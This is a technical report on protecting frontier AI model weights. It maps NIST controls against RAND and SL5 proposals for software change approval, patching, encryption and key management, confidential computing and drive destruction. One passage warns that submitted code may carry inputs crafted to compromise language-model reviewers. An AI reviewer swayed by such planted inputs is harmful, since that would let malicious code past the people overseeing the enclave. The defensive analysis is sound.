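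Some compilers generate new kernels during a job to suit the size of its data, so an allowlist of file hashes can't include those kernels in advance. The developer can instead generate kernels beforehand on a build machine and keep the compiler off the machines that hold weights, but a job will then fail or slow down if the developer didn't prepare a kernel for its data size.

AI agents make advance approval even harder, because one agent may write and run hundreds of short programs in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They let such programs run without full human review, but only in the confined environments outside the enclaves. The closest catalog entry, CM-7(6), confines chosen user-installed software and limits its privileges, but the high baseline omits it.

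Even if every operation is signed, an intruder can combine approved operations to get data out, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, one signed operation might copy a block of accelerator memory to a new location, and another might send the contents of that location to the host. Each has a legitimate use, but together they export weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or allowing only fused kernels, which combine several operations into one program, after verifying that they can't leak data alone or together. Fused kernels don't require the chip vendor's cooperation but may make the developer's software more complex.

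### Three policies for change

A developer can freeze all its software, freeze only the machines that touch weights, or automate approval so that changes move quickly everywhere.

| Policy | Attacks it stops | Attacks it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | Malicious updates and unapproved programs | Known flaws that stay unpatched | No new research code or faster kernels |
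| Freeze only machines that touch weights | Unreviewed code reading the weights | Flaws or malicious code that reviewers miss | Slower work on weights and two environments to maintain |
| Automate approval | Tampering between review and installation | Malicious source code that passes the checks, or theft of the signing key | Building and guarding the approval system |

A complete software freeze suits a single training run, where a library update partway through can change numerical results, better than it suits a whole company. A freeze also conflicts with SI-2, which requires security updates. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's computer, more than two years after a patch came out.

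The SL5 draft proposes freezing only the machines that touch weights, which allows rapid prototyping on the rest of the research network. Most experimental code then never needs a full security review. The policy's weak point is the transfer of code into the enclave. An intruder on the research network can plant something malicious in promising code and wait for a researcher to submit it, so reviewers have to treat code from the company's own researchers as untrusted.

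Automated approval relies on signed, reproducible builds. A build turns source code into a program, and it is reproducible if the same source always yields an identical file. Two separate machines can then build the program and compare hashes, so an intruder would have to compromise both to change the program undetected. Accelerator code is harder to build reproducibly because some compilers time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, which can vary from one build to the next. The developer has to record the compiler's choice and reuse it in later builds.

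The signing key becomes a target because whoever controls it can approve anything. RAND reports that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. An AI reviewer is another possible weakness. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code may contain inputs designed to compromise review by language models, so an AI reviewer's approval alone shouldn't be enough to admit code to an enclave.

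The most practical policy for a frontier developer is probably to freeze the software on machines that handle model weights, and to allow changes only through automated builds and signing. People can then spend their time reviewing source code, which automation handles least well, because the build system does the copying and comparing that is error-prone by hand.

### A new attention kernel from commit to rollback

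Suppose an engineer writes a faster kernel for attention, the operation in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. If attention takes 30 percent of each training step and the new kernel doubles its speed, the time per step falls to

0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.85

of what it was. On a run that costs $5 million a week, every week of delay wastes $750,000, and every day about $107,000. The figures are invented, but savings of this size would give staff a strong reason to look for a way around a slow review.

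On Monday at 9 a.m. the engineer commits the kernel's source code. The review system records the proposed change, notifies the approvers and blocks the change until they approve it, as CM-3(1) requires. If an AI agent wrote the kernel, the system records both the agent and the person who ran it, and neither can approve the change.

Two people, one of them from the security team, review the kernel's code. They check that it reads only the data it needs and writes only to its declared output, because a malicious kernel could leave a copy of some weights where a later operation would pick them up. The kernel handles weights directly, so the developer should apply RAND's SL4 rule for weight-interface code, which requires at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. The kernel was proposed on Monday at 9 a.m., so it can be approved on Tuesday at 9 a.m. at the earliest.

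Meanwhile, engineers test the new kernel in the separate environment that CM-4(1) requires. They compare its results and speed with the old kernel's and check that it stays within its assigned memory. They can use random numbers in place of real weights, since the kernel does the same arithmetic on either. The test machines then hold no real weights, so they don't need the enclave's protection.

Two isolated machines build the approved source with the same compiler version. Before signing the file, the signing service checks that the hashes of the two builds match and that both approvals are present. At SL4, RAND asks that all software meet Level 3 of SLSA, a specification for proving how a program was built. RAND cautions that SLSA doesn't detect malicious source code and doesn't cover a program's dependencies, which the developer has to check separately.

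When the developer rolls out a new kernel, the enclave's machines verify its signature under SI-7(15), and the developer adds it to the allowlist, the inventory and the baseline configuration. A few serving machines run it first. The training job switches over at a checkpoint, so engineers can return to that point if the results go wrong. Under CM-4(2), staff then confirm that the affected safeguards still work, for instance by trying to load an unsigned kernel. RAND's SL3 adds frequent comparisons between the security software in use and a read-only "gold image". A mismatch needs correcting whether it comes from a break-in or an honest mistake.

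On Friday the new kernel gives wrong answers for very long inputs. The on-call engineer rolls back to the previous version, which the developer kept, as CM-2(3) requires. That version is already signed and approved, so the rollback doesn't involve another 24-hour wait.

An intruder could also use rollback to load an old signed kernel with a known flaw, because a signature shows who approved a program but not whether it is still safe. SI-2(6) calls for removing old versions after an update, but no baseline includes it, and removing all of them would make rollback impossible. The developer can keep one or two recent versions and take any version with a known security flaw off the allowlist, even if its signature is valid.

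### Fast patches and slow reviews

SI-2 requires an organization to test security updates and install them within a period it sets, so a company could choose 180 days and comply. The high baseline adds SI-2(2), which requires automated checks for missing updates. It does not include SI-2(3), which covers measuring how long repairs take, or SI-2(4), which covers automated patching tools.

Under RAND's deadlines, production systems must install security updates within 21 days at SL2 and critical ones within seven days at SL3. The deadlines also cover firmware, and a machine that misses one loses access. Speed matters because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. RAND notes that attackers have exploited flaws in one vendor's remote-access products within days of the fix.

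Installing updates quickly also carries a risk, because an update may be malicious. RAND cites the 2022 compromise of PyTorch-nightly, the framework's prerelease version, in which an attacker replaced a dependency with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data. The developers exposed were those who had promptly installed the newest version.

RAND's seven-day deadline and 24-hour wait are compatible because the wait takes only one of the seven days. The wait is meant to stop an intruder who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. The deadline does conflict with another SL4 measure, a strict allowlist that admits an application only after a thorough review has ruled out significant vulnerabilities. RAND judged in 2024 that popular machine learning platforms would likely fail such a review because of their many dependencies, and that securing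 them or building an in-house alternative would take "a very significant effort".

RAND had good grounds for that judgment. In December 2023 and January 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let attackers run code remotely, and four critical flaws in MLflow, a tool for managing experiments. RAND also says that high-severity flaws in accelerator drivers are frequent. Since then, AI coding tools have probably made an in-house replacement cheaper to write, though someone still has to review it. The hardware doesn't yet make up for weak software. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that current accelerators lack mechanisms against composition attacks, and that code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor.

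RAND allows exceptions to the allowlist for an important business need. A developer that trains its models in PyTorch will always have such a need, so the exception could make the allowlist ineffective unless the developer limits it to named versions and gives it an end date.

The amount of software largely determines whether a developer can review updates properly and still meet the deadline. Suppose an enclave's software image contains 300 packages, each with one update a month, and a careful review takes four hours. The reviews would take 1,200 hours a month, or seven and a half full-time reviewers. With 30 packages, they would take 120 hours, which one reviewer could handle. Removing unused packages also removes undiscovered flaws, which no patch can fix.

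For urgent flaws, the developer can reduce the exposure first and patch afterward. It might turn off the vulnerable feature, block the connection that reaches it, or stop new jobs on the affected machines while reviewers examine the update. It can also fill in SI-2's blank with different deadlines for different machines, such as two days for login servers and boundary devices, which outsiders can reach, and seven for machines inside the enclave. If a patch for the enclave isn't ready by the seventh day, RAND's rule would require cutting off the machines' access, so the developer needs enough spare capacity to work without some of them.

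## Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys

Encryption protects the weights from someone who pulls a drive out of a storage server or taps a cable between two buildings, because the stolen data is useless without its key. Permissions and approved software don't protect against either attack. But a developer that encrypts everything still has to guard the keys and the machines that use them. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to copy onto a slip of paper, and any machine that trains or runs the model has to work on decrypted weights.

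### What the high baseline asks for

SC-8 protects data in transit, as SC-28 protects stored data. The organization chooses whether to protect the confidentiality of transmitted information, its integrity, or both, and SC-8(1) requires it to do so with cryptography. Thiergart and colleagues choose both, which makes sense for weights because an intruder on the network could alter a checkpoint as well as copy it.

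SC-13 (cryptographic protection) has two blanks, one for the uses of cryptography and one for the type each use requires. NIST's discussion mentions products that have passed federal testing, but the control's text doesn't require them. A private developer could fill in the blanks with "checkpoints" and "AES-256" (a standard cipher with a 256-bit key) and comply even if it used an untested library.

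SC-12, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management*, lets an organization write its own key management requirements and use manual procedures. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* is the natural guide for writing those requirements. The high baseline adds only SC-12(1), which covers keeping information available if a key is lost. It omits SC-28(3), which covers protected key storage, so a developer can meet the baseline while storing the key in a file next to the checkpoint.

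| Entry | Baselines | A value that protects weights |
|---|---|---|
| SC-8 and SC-8(1) | Moderate, high | Confidentiality and integrity |
| SC-12 | All three | "Wrapping keys stay inside hardware modules; data keys go only to approved jobs" |
| SC-12(1) | High | No blank to fill |
| SC-13 | All three | "Validated modules for all encryption of weights and keys" |
| SC-28 and SC-28(1) | Moderate, high | "All stored copies of weights, on every drive and backup" |
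| IA-3 | Moderate, high | "Every machine that requests a key to the weights" |

IA-3 requires the system to identify and authenticate devices selected by the organization before they connect. It belongs with the cryptographic controls because a key server has to identify the machine requesting a key.

Organizations usually meet SC-8(1) on a network with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures websites. NIST (2026) announced in November that its next TLS guidance will say servers "may" support the older version 1.2, instead of "should" as it says now. A developer controls both ends of its internal connections, so it can require version 1.3 today.

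### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

A cryptographic module is the software or device that encrypts data, such as a code library or a sealed box that holds keys. FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for these modules. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the program that validates them. An independent, accredited laboratory tests each module, and the two organizations review its report before issuing a certificate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, more than 1,000 validated modules are active. Federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module, and NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated one as unprotected plaintext.

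The standard has four security levels. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* summarizes what the upper three add:

- Level 1 has no physical protection beyond ordinary components, and software modules often have this level.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering and login by role.
- Level 3 adds detection of tampering, a response to it, and login by individual identity.
- Level 4 adds physical protection against advanced attacks.

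A NIST certificate for a cryptographic module covers less than buyers tend to assume. NIST validated the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable. The certificate lasts until November 2031 and applies only to the module "when operated in approved mode". It gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside the module, which may be weak.

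Each certificate names the version that passed and, where relevant, the operating environment. NIST's *Validated Modules* says the standard sets no requirements for a module's supply chain, so the program doesn't assess who made it. NIST advises buyers to get a signed letter from the vendor giving the certificate number, then compare the product with that certificate's entry.

808bits' blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) reports an estimate from a sales engineer at a large vendor of key-storage hardware that over 90 percent of customers who buy the validated version run it with the validated mode switched off. That is one person's estimate, but it is reason enough to ask a developer which mode its modules run in. The post also describes a certified YubiKey (a hardware login key) that was weaker than the consumer model because of a flaw in the self-tests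 the standard requires.

Validation is slow. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* shows that one product spent at least 341 days in the government's queue, including 250 waiting for a reviewer to start, not counting the earlier laboratory work. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts about 19 months from the release of OpenSSL 3.5, a widely used encryption library, to its certificate in November 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 30 November 2026, including a solid-state drive from SK hynix that had been awaiting review since August 2025.

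Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, lost their active status and moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026, the date NIST had set (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). They weren't revoked, so agencies may keep historical modules in existing systems after weighing the risk, but shouldn't put them in new ones. The change matters to a private developer mostly because old security plans may still cite FIPS 140-2 certificates for new clusters, where an agency shouldn't use them.

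### Encrypting a checkpoint

Envelope encryption is the usual way to encrypt large files. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device built to use keys without revealing them.

The 12,500-host cluster from the logging example saves a 10-terabyte (TB) checkpoint containing 2 TB of weights and 8 TB of optimizer data. Each host writes one 800 MB piece. On ordinary hardware, the weights or the keys are readable during most of the steps.

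| Step | What happens | What is readable, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Save | Each host copies its piece out of accelerator memory | Weights in accelerator and host memory |
| Encrypt | The host generates a random data key and encrypts the piece | Weights and data key in host memory |
| Wrap | The HSM encrypts the data key, and the host erases its own copy | Data key in host memory, then in the HSM |
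| Store | Storage servers keep the encrypted piece with its wrapped key | File names, sizes and times only |
| Request | The key server checks the job, its code and the machine | No weights or keys |
| Release | The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it for that machine | Data key in the HSM, then in host memory |
| Load | The host decrypts the piece and passes it to the accelerators | Weights and data key in host memory; weights in accelerator memory and on the links between chips |
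| Rotate | The HSM unwraps the data keys and wraps them with a new key | Data keys in the HSM |

The cipher itself forces some division into pieces. AES-GCM, the usual choice because it detects changes as well as hiding the content, can encrypt at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits in one operation. That is about 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB. For the 2 TB of weights alone:

2,000 GB ÷ 68.7 GB = 29.1, so at least 30 pieces

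Encrypting the whole 10 TB checkpoint requires splitting it into at least 146 pieces. The cluster's 800 MB pieces are far below the size limit, but a developer that merges them into one file for a backup has to split that file again before encrypting it.

AES-GCM also requires a different number, called a nonce, for each encryption under the same key. Reusing a nonce with that key can expose the content and let an attacker forge changes. Using a new data key for every piece of every checkpoint largely removes this risk, since each key encrypts only once. AES-GCM can also bind an unencrypted label to each piece. If the label contains the run, the step and the piece number, an intruder can't swap in a piece from an older checkpoint without being detected.

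Separate keys also limit what an intruder on one host can read. If the key server gives each host only the key for its own piece, the intruder can decrypt 1/12,500 of the checkpoint, instead of all of it as with a single key.

The load on the HSM is manageable. The hosts in the logging example open weight files 1.25 million times a day, which averages about 14 key releases a second. Load peaks when a run restarts and every host requests a key at once. An HSM that unwraps 1,000 keys a second, an invented but modest figure, would take 12.5 seconds to handle those requests.

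Replacing the wrapping key takes much less work than replacing the data keys. The HSM rewraps 12,500 data keys of 32 bytes each, 400 KB in total, and the 10 TB of encrypted data doesn't need to be encrypted again. This helps if someone may have learned the old wrapping key but never copied the wrapped data keys. If a data key has leaked, the developer has to re-encrypt the piece of data it protects with a new key, but this doesn't protect any encrypted copy the thief already has.

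The cap on outgoing data does not protect those 400 KB of data keys, because RAND's capped research server may send out 400 KB an hour. A thief who has already stolen an encrypted backup could get every data key for it through that server in one hour, whereas sending the 2 TB of weights would take about 570 years. The developer should therefore count encrypted copies as weights when applying the cap, and keep data keys out of reach of any code a researcher can run.

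The key server can check most of the earlier controls before it releases a key to an approved job. It can require a token that names the person who submitted the job, a signature on the code, a working log connection, and a match between the job and the checkpoint it requests. If the server checks only a password, anyone who has the password can get the weights, however strong the cipher is.

Delivering the data key to the requesting machine normally relies on public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. An eavesdropper can record the traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's move to replacements. Few validated products have them yet, and Hurst found that 22 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records cover ML-KEM, the new standard method for establishing a shared key. How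 much this matters for weights depends on how long a stolen model stays useful or dangerous. A model that trails the frontier in three years may have little commercial value, but any help it gives with building a weapon will still work.

### Keeping the host out

Ordinary encryption leaves the weights readable in the host's memory, so the machine's administrators can still copy them. Confidential computing could prevent this with hardware that isolates data from the host while the chip is processing it.

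It begins with attestation, which for an accelerator works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip.
2. At startup, the chip computes a hash of its firmware and records it.
3. The key server sends the chip a fresh random number, so that an old answer won't work.
4. The chip signs the number, the hash and a temporary public key with a key that traces back to its identity key.
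5. The server checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved firmware.
6. If both pass, the server encrypts the data key so that only this chip can read it.

IA-3 alone doesn't require any of this. A developer could meet it by checking a network address or an ordinary certificate stored on the host's disk. The catalog has an enhancement for device attestation, IA-3(4), but no baseline includes it.

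Attestation shows which software a chip loaded, but not whether that software has flaws or where the chip is. An attacker can buy a genuine accelerator, run genuine firmware on it and pass steps 1 to 5. The key server therefore also has to check the chip's identity against an inventory of the developer's own machines. IA-3 supports this check by requiring devices to be "uniquely" identified.

For memory isolation, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to deny the host access to its protected memory, under settings that the host can't override even with full privileges. The accelerator has to block that access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting outgoing data before it restores access. Weights then pass through the host only in encrypted form, which removes the entries for host memory from the checkpoint table.

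The third part is encrypting the links between accelerators, which carry weights and gradients unencrypted on an ordinary cluster. SC-8(1) arguably covers these links already. But an organization could read "transmission" as applying only to its network and leave out the cables inside a rack, so its plan should name these links explicitly.

The weights remain unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and computing cores because the chip can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for tamper protection around those parts too, possibly with automatic erasure when a sensor trips.

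Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, so a flaw in that processor can undo the accelerator's protection. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. That exclusion is serious for weights in a rented data center, where the owner's staff can open the racks. Academic researchers have placed probes between server processors and their memory and recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key server will send it the data keys. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require trusting the host's processor, but a developer can't count on having it for its next cluster.

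Validation of the cryptographic modules is a separate gap. NIST's review queue displayed 172 modules at the end of November 2026, and none were from Nvidia. Nine more entries were hidden, and the queue doesn't include certificates already issued, so a buyer should ask the vendor for a certificate number. Amazon had three entries in the queue for the HSM behind its cloud key service. A developer may therefore be able to get validated protection for its wrapping keys well before it can get the same for the chip that uses the weights.

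Confidential computing also slows computation, mostly when data moves between chips or between a chip and its host. A serving machine loads the weights once and then exchanges little but text with the host, so the slowdown should be small. Training moves gradients between chips at every step, and encrypting that traffic takes resources away from the training itself. If encryption made each step a hypothetical 5 percent longer, a run that costs $5 million a week would cost another $250,000 for each week's worth of training. A developer should measure the slowdown on its own training job, because a result from running a chatbot on one accelerator is a poor guide to training on thousands of linked ones.

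### What RAND and the SL5 draft demand

RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4 and a hardware vault for the weights at SL5. It also cites a "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but the standard stops at Level 4, so a developer that follows RAND has to describe in its own words the physical protection it wants.

For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require traffic to pass through two network encryptors in series, each validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and each from a different manufacturer, so that an attacker needs a flaw in both. They note that government contractors can get encryptors certified by the National Security Agency to a higher standard, and they leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

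| Measure | Who asks for it | Nearest NIST entry | In the high baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Thiergart and colleagues | SC-8(1) | Yes, if the plan counts them as transmission |
| Keys in hardware that the host can't read | Thiergart and colleagues | SC-28(3) | No |
| Accelerator memory closed to the host | RAND at SL4; Thiergart and colleagues | SC-49 | No |
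| Proof of approved firmware at startup | Thiergart and colleagues | IA-3(4), SI-7(9) | No |
| Two encryptors from different suppliers | Thiergart and colleagues | SC-29 | No |
| Hardware vault for the weights | RAND at SL5 | SC-28(3), for keys only | No |

Encryptors from two manufacturers could contain the same cryptographic library, in which case one bug could defeat both. Hurst reports that vendors can now obtain a certificate in their own name for the unchanged OpenSSL module. The developer should ask each supplier which cryptographic code its product uses.

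### Patches that cost a module its certificate

A certificate applies to one version of a module, so a patched module lacks validation until the program approves it. Zorz (2026) makes the general point in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate records what was evaluated, in which version and configuration, and doesn't show that the product is secure today.

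RAND allows seven days for critical updates at SL3, but the Intel module spent 341 days in the queue. Resubmitting a module for one small fix is probably quicker than a first validation, but is unlikely to take only a week. Newer versions also soon follow validated ones. Version 4 of Amazon's AWS-LC library is among the recently validated modules that Hurst lists, and version 5 was under review by late October.

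An agency has no good option here, because the patched module counts as no encryption and the validated one has a known vulnerability. A private developer with no such contract should install the patch, record the lapse in validation in its security plan, and ask the vendor when the new version will go to the laboratory. Outside evaluators shouldn't mark the developer down for the gap, because a company that keeps running a vulnerable module to stay on a validated version is less secure.

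The developer can also make the conflict rarer by limiting the validated module to the cipher and the key handling. Most flaws will then turn up in the surrounding software, which the developer can patch without changing the module. The operating environment needs attention too, because a certificate may cover a library on one version of an operating system. A cluster that updates its kernel every few weeks will soon be running the library outside the configuration that the laboratory tested.

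### Whether anyone should be able to recover a lost key

Encryption gives a saboteur an easy way to destroy a model. Erasing one 32-byte wrapping key, deliberately or by accident, makes every checkpoint protected by it unreadable. Owners can erase a drive the same way, by destroying its key. Organizations commonly meet SC-12(1), the control enhancement on availability, by keeping spare keys, according to NIST's comment in myctrl.tools' *SC-12(1) Availability*.

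An attacker could steal any spare copy of a key, which is presumably why RAND's SL5 measures rule out key recovery. A developer that rates availability LOW can use NIST's tailoring rules to drop SC-12(1), which requires information to remain available when keys are lost. CNSS drops it for such systems. But the unreleased checkpoint was rated LOW on the assumption that losing one copy wouldn't matter much. That assumption is wrong if all the checkpoints from a run depend on a single wrapping key, because losing the key would make all of them unreadable.

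Splitting the key eases the tradeoff between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. With a method called secret sharing, five people can each hold a share of the key. Any three of them can rebuild it, while two shares together reveal nothing about it. To use invented figures, suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of giving their share to a thief and a 5 percent chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

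| Arrangement | Thief gets the key | Developer loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 1% | 5% |
| Five people each hold the whole key | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| Five people hold shares, any three suffice | 0.001% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key among five holders is safer on both counts than giving it to one. This comparison assumes that shares are lost or stolen independently, which may not hold, because a fire could destroy several shares stored in one building and a capable state might target all five holders. The holders should work at different sites and enter their shares directly into an HSM, so that the rebuilt key never appears on an ordinary computer.

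A developer can decide separately for each copy of the weights whether its keys should be recoverable. A serving site that loses its key can request a fresh copy of the weights from the central store, so its keys can be unrecoverable. The central store needs a way to recover its keys, at least until the model is obsolete. The safest way may be to keep the same wrapping key in a second HSM at another site, which guards against a broken device without giving any person part of the key. It doesn't guard against an administrator who can erase both HSMs, so deleting a wrapping key should be one of the actions that require two people.

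## Handling and destroying the drives that hold weights

A drive that someone carries out of a data center bypasses the cap on outgoing data. An 8 TB drive can hold 16 copies of a 0.5 TB model, which would take 320 years to send over the network under RAND's SL4 cap. Drives regularly leave data centers when they fail, wear out or go back to their makers. The media protection (MP) family covers how an organization stores, moves and disposes of drives.

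### The media protection family

NIST puts ten MP entries in the high baseline. MP-1 requires a written policy and procedures, and the table covers the other nine.

| Entry | Baselines | What it requires | A value that protects weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-2, access | All three | Only chosen roles may handle chosen media | "Any drive that has ever held weights: drive technicians and weight custodians" |
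| MP-3, marking | Moderate, high | Labels that show handling limits, with exemptions inside controlled areas | "Exempt only inside locked cages" |
| MP-4, storage | Moderate, high | Physical control of media until sanitization or destruction | "All such drives, in locked cages or the failed-drive safe" |
| MP-5, transport | Moderate, high | Protection, accountability and records outside controlled areas | "Encryption, a sealed case and two couriers" |
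| MP-6, sanitization | All three | Removal of data before disposal, release or reuse | "Purge before reuse inside the company; destroy before release" |
| MP-6(1) | High | Approval, tracking and verification of each disposal | No blank to fill |
| MP-6(2) | High | Tests of sanitization equipment and procedures | "Every three months" |
| MP-6(3) | High | Nondestructive wiping of portable drives before connection | "Before first use and before each loading" |
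| MP-7, use | All three | Limits or bans on chosen types of media | "No portable drives on machines that hold weights, except for approved transfers" |

A company that lists only "backup tapes and USB sticks" as its media can satisfy MP-2, MP-4 and MP-5 even if failed drives from its serving machines pile up in an open bin. A label that reads "model weights" shows a thief which drive to take, so a bar code that only the developer's inventory system can interpret is safer.

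No baseline includes MP-5(3), which requires a named custodian during transport, or MP-6(7), which requires two people to authorize sanitization. A developer should add both. MP-6(7) would make it harder for a technician to steal a drive and record it as destroyed.

### What counts as media in a cluster

The federal guide to removing data from media is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). NIST released a draft of the guide's second revision in July 2025 and the final version in September. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard count hard drives, flash memory, working memory, networking devices and cloud storage as information storage media. Paper also counts, including notes from an isolated research room.

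Storage arrays are the most obvious place where a cluster holds weights. The local disks of serving machines are easier to overlook because staff may think of a cached model as temporary, even though it stays on the disk after a shutdown. Backup copies may be in another building, and CP-9(8), in the moderate and high baselines, covers encrypting them. Laptop drives also count if anyone has ever copied weights to them, which is most likely with a small or compressed model.

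An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the board may also carry flash memory for firmware or logs. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest asking the vendor for a statement of volatility, which lists the parts that keep data. They warn that vendors describe these details differently, so buyers should compare statements carefully.

### Clear, purge and destroy

SP 800-88 has three methods of sanitization. The first, clearing, overwrites every location that a user can address. This stops someone who simply plugs the drive in, but flash drives have spare cells that ordinary write commands can't reach. SP 800-88 gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900 GB. In the same proportions, a drive with 8 TB of addressable capacity would have about 1.1 TB out of reach, more than twice the size of the model. SP 800-88 advises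 against the old practice of overwriting a drive as many as 39 times, and recommends a stronger method instead.

Purging makes data recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, and can leave the drive usable. On a flash drive, it normally relies on the drive's built-in sanitize commands, which can reach the spare cells. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented these commands properly. Chandramouli and Hibbard's sample vendor statement describes a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored, tries to rewrite that spot, then continues and can still report success. A developer should ask the manufacturer about such cases before buying 20,000 drives.

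Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting 8 TB at 500 MB a second takes about four and a half hours. Cryptographic erase fails if the drive held unencrypted weights before someone turned encryption on, or if a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

A surviving key is a particular problem with the envelope encryption described earlier, because the hardware security module can still unwrap the data keys stored on a drive after the drive is gone, and the developer can't destroy the wrapping key without losing other data too. A drive that also encrypts everything with its own key avoids this problem, because the developer can destroy that key without affecting other drives.

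Destruction makes both the data and the drive unrecoverable. Melting, incineration and disintegration qualify, but drilling a hole may leave parts of the drive readable. The guide also advises against shredding or pulverizing drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely. If an 8 TB drive contains 64 memory chips, each chip holds 125 GB, as much as the useful quarter of the model, and might pass through a coarse shredder intact. A single chip would probably hold scattered fragments of many files, but a developer shouldn't rely on that.

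Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash memory. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a summary published by a seller of data-erasure software, that the final guide no longer accepts degaussing as a method of destruction even for magnetic disks. Connolly also reports a new caution that future computers, including quantum computers, could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time.

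A drive that no longer responds can't carry out commands to clear or purge its data or erase its encryption key. The data may still be intact, because the fault may be in the electronics rather than the memory. Built-in encryption may not protect it, since a drive whose owner never turned on the access lock decrypts for anyone who gets it working again. The developer therefore usually has to destroy the drive, unless the host encrypted its data with a key that is unique to that drive and stored elsewhere. In that case, the developer can destroy the key instead.

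### One drive from delivery to destruction

For example, when an 8 TB flash drive arrives for a serving machine, staff record its serial number. They also turn on its encryption and access lock before it holds any data, so that cryptographic erasure will work later.

The machine is one of eight that share one copy of the model, and it caches its shard, a 62.5 GB eighth of the weights, on its drive. The inventory now lists the drive as having held weights. That entry should be permanent, because deleting the cached file doesn't remove the data from the drive's spare cells.

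Nineteen months later the drive stops responding. The developer destroys any of its keys stored elsewhere. A technician and a witness remove the drive, scan its serial number and lock it in a safe inside the same cage. A supplier's technician who isn't authorized to access the weights must have a qualified escort under MA-5(1), a maintenance enhancement that only the high baseline includes.

The drive can't be purged, so staff put it through a disintegrator on site. Sending it intact to a disposal company would mean transporting it under MP-5 and trusting more people. The witness checks the remains and signs the record.

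Chandramouli and Hibbard list what such a certificate should contain. It should identify the drive by manufacturer, model, serial number and media type, and state where the drive came from. It should also record the method, technique and tool used, how staff verified the result, where the remains went, and who signed the certificate, when and where.

A file full of certificates shows only that the drives listed in it were destroyed. To find missing drives, the developer has to compare the certificates with its delivery records:

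drives delivered = drives in use + drives in storage + drives destroyed

If the two sides differ by three, the developer has three drives to find, each big enough for the whole model.

### Two hundred failed drives a year

Suppose a developer has 20,000 of these drives and 1 percent fail each year:

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 drives

That is about four a week. If staff mishandle one failed drive in a hundred, an invented rate, and each error is independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is

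1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87 percent

Planned replacement produces far more drives to dispose of than failures do. A developer with 20,000 drives that replaces them all every five years disposes of an average of 4,000 a year. Most of these still work, so staff can purge them before destroying them, which makes a mistake in either step less serious.

The harm from one lost drive depends on how the developer divides the model among drives. The table assumes that the weights are unencrypted.

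| What each drive holds | What a thief needs |
|---|---|
| The whole model, 500 GB | One drive |
| One of eight shards, 62.5 GB | Eight matching drives for the whole model, or possibly two for a useful quarter |
| An equal share of a single copy spread over all 20,000 drives, 25 MB | All 20,000 drives for the whole model; the year's 200 failed drives yield 5 GB, or 1 percent |

Sharding helps most when the shards are small and each drive holds few of them. But storage systems often keep duplicates, and a drive may hold shards of many checkpoints. Sharding doesn't help at all on a serving machine that caches the whole model.

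Encryption protects the data in all three cases, as long as the thief can't get the keys. The developer should still destroy the drives, because a thief can keep an encrypted drive for years and wait for a key to leak.

### Warranty returns

A supplier that replaces a failed drive under warranty often wants the old one back. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a drive sent out for maintenance as still under the organization's control if the contract keeps its data confidential. They treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside that control if it won't be returned. Connolly reports that the final guide advises destroying highly sensitive media that leave the organization. A developer that follows this advice can't return the drive intact, and the supplier may refuse to replace a destroyed drive.

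Before buying drives, the developer should negotiate a warranty that lets it keep failed ones. Otherwise, it can keep them anyway, forgo the warranty replacements and buy new drives, which is a small expense for keeping the weights out of a supplier's repair shop. At an invented price of $1,500 each, replacing 200 drives a year would cost $300,000, about as much as ten hours of the $5-million-a-week training run used as an example earlier.

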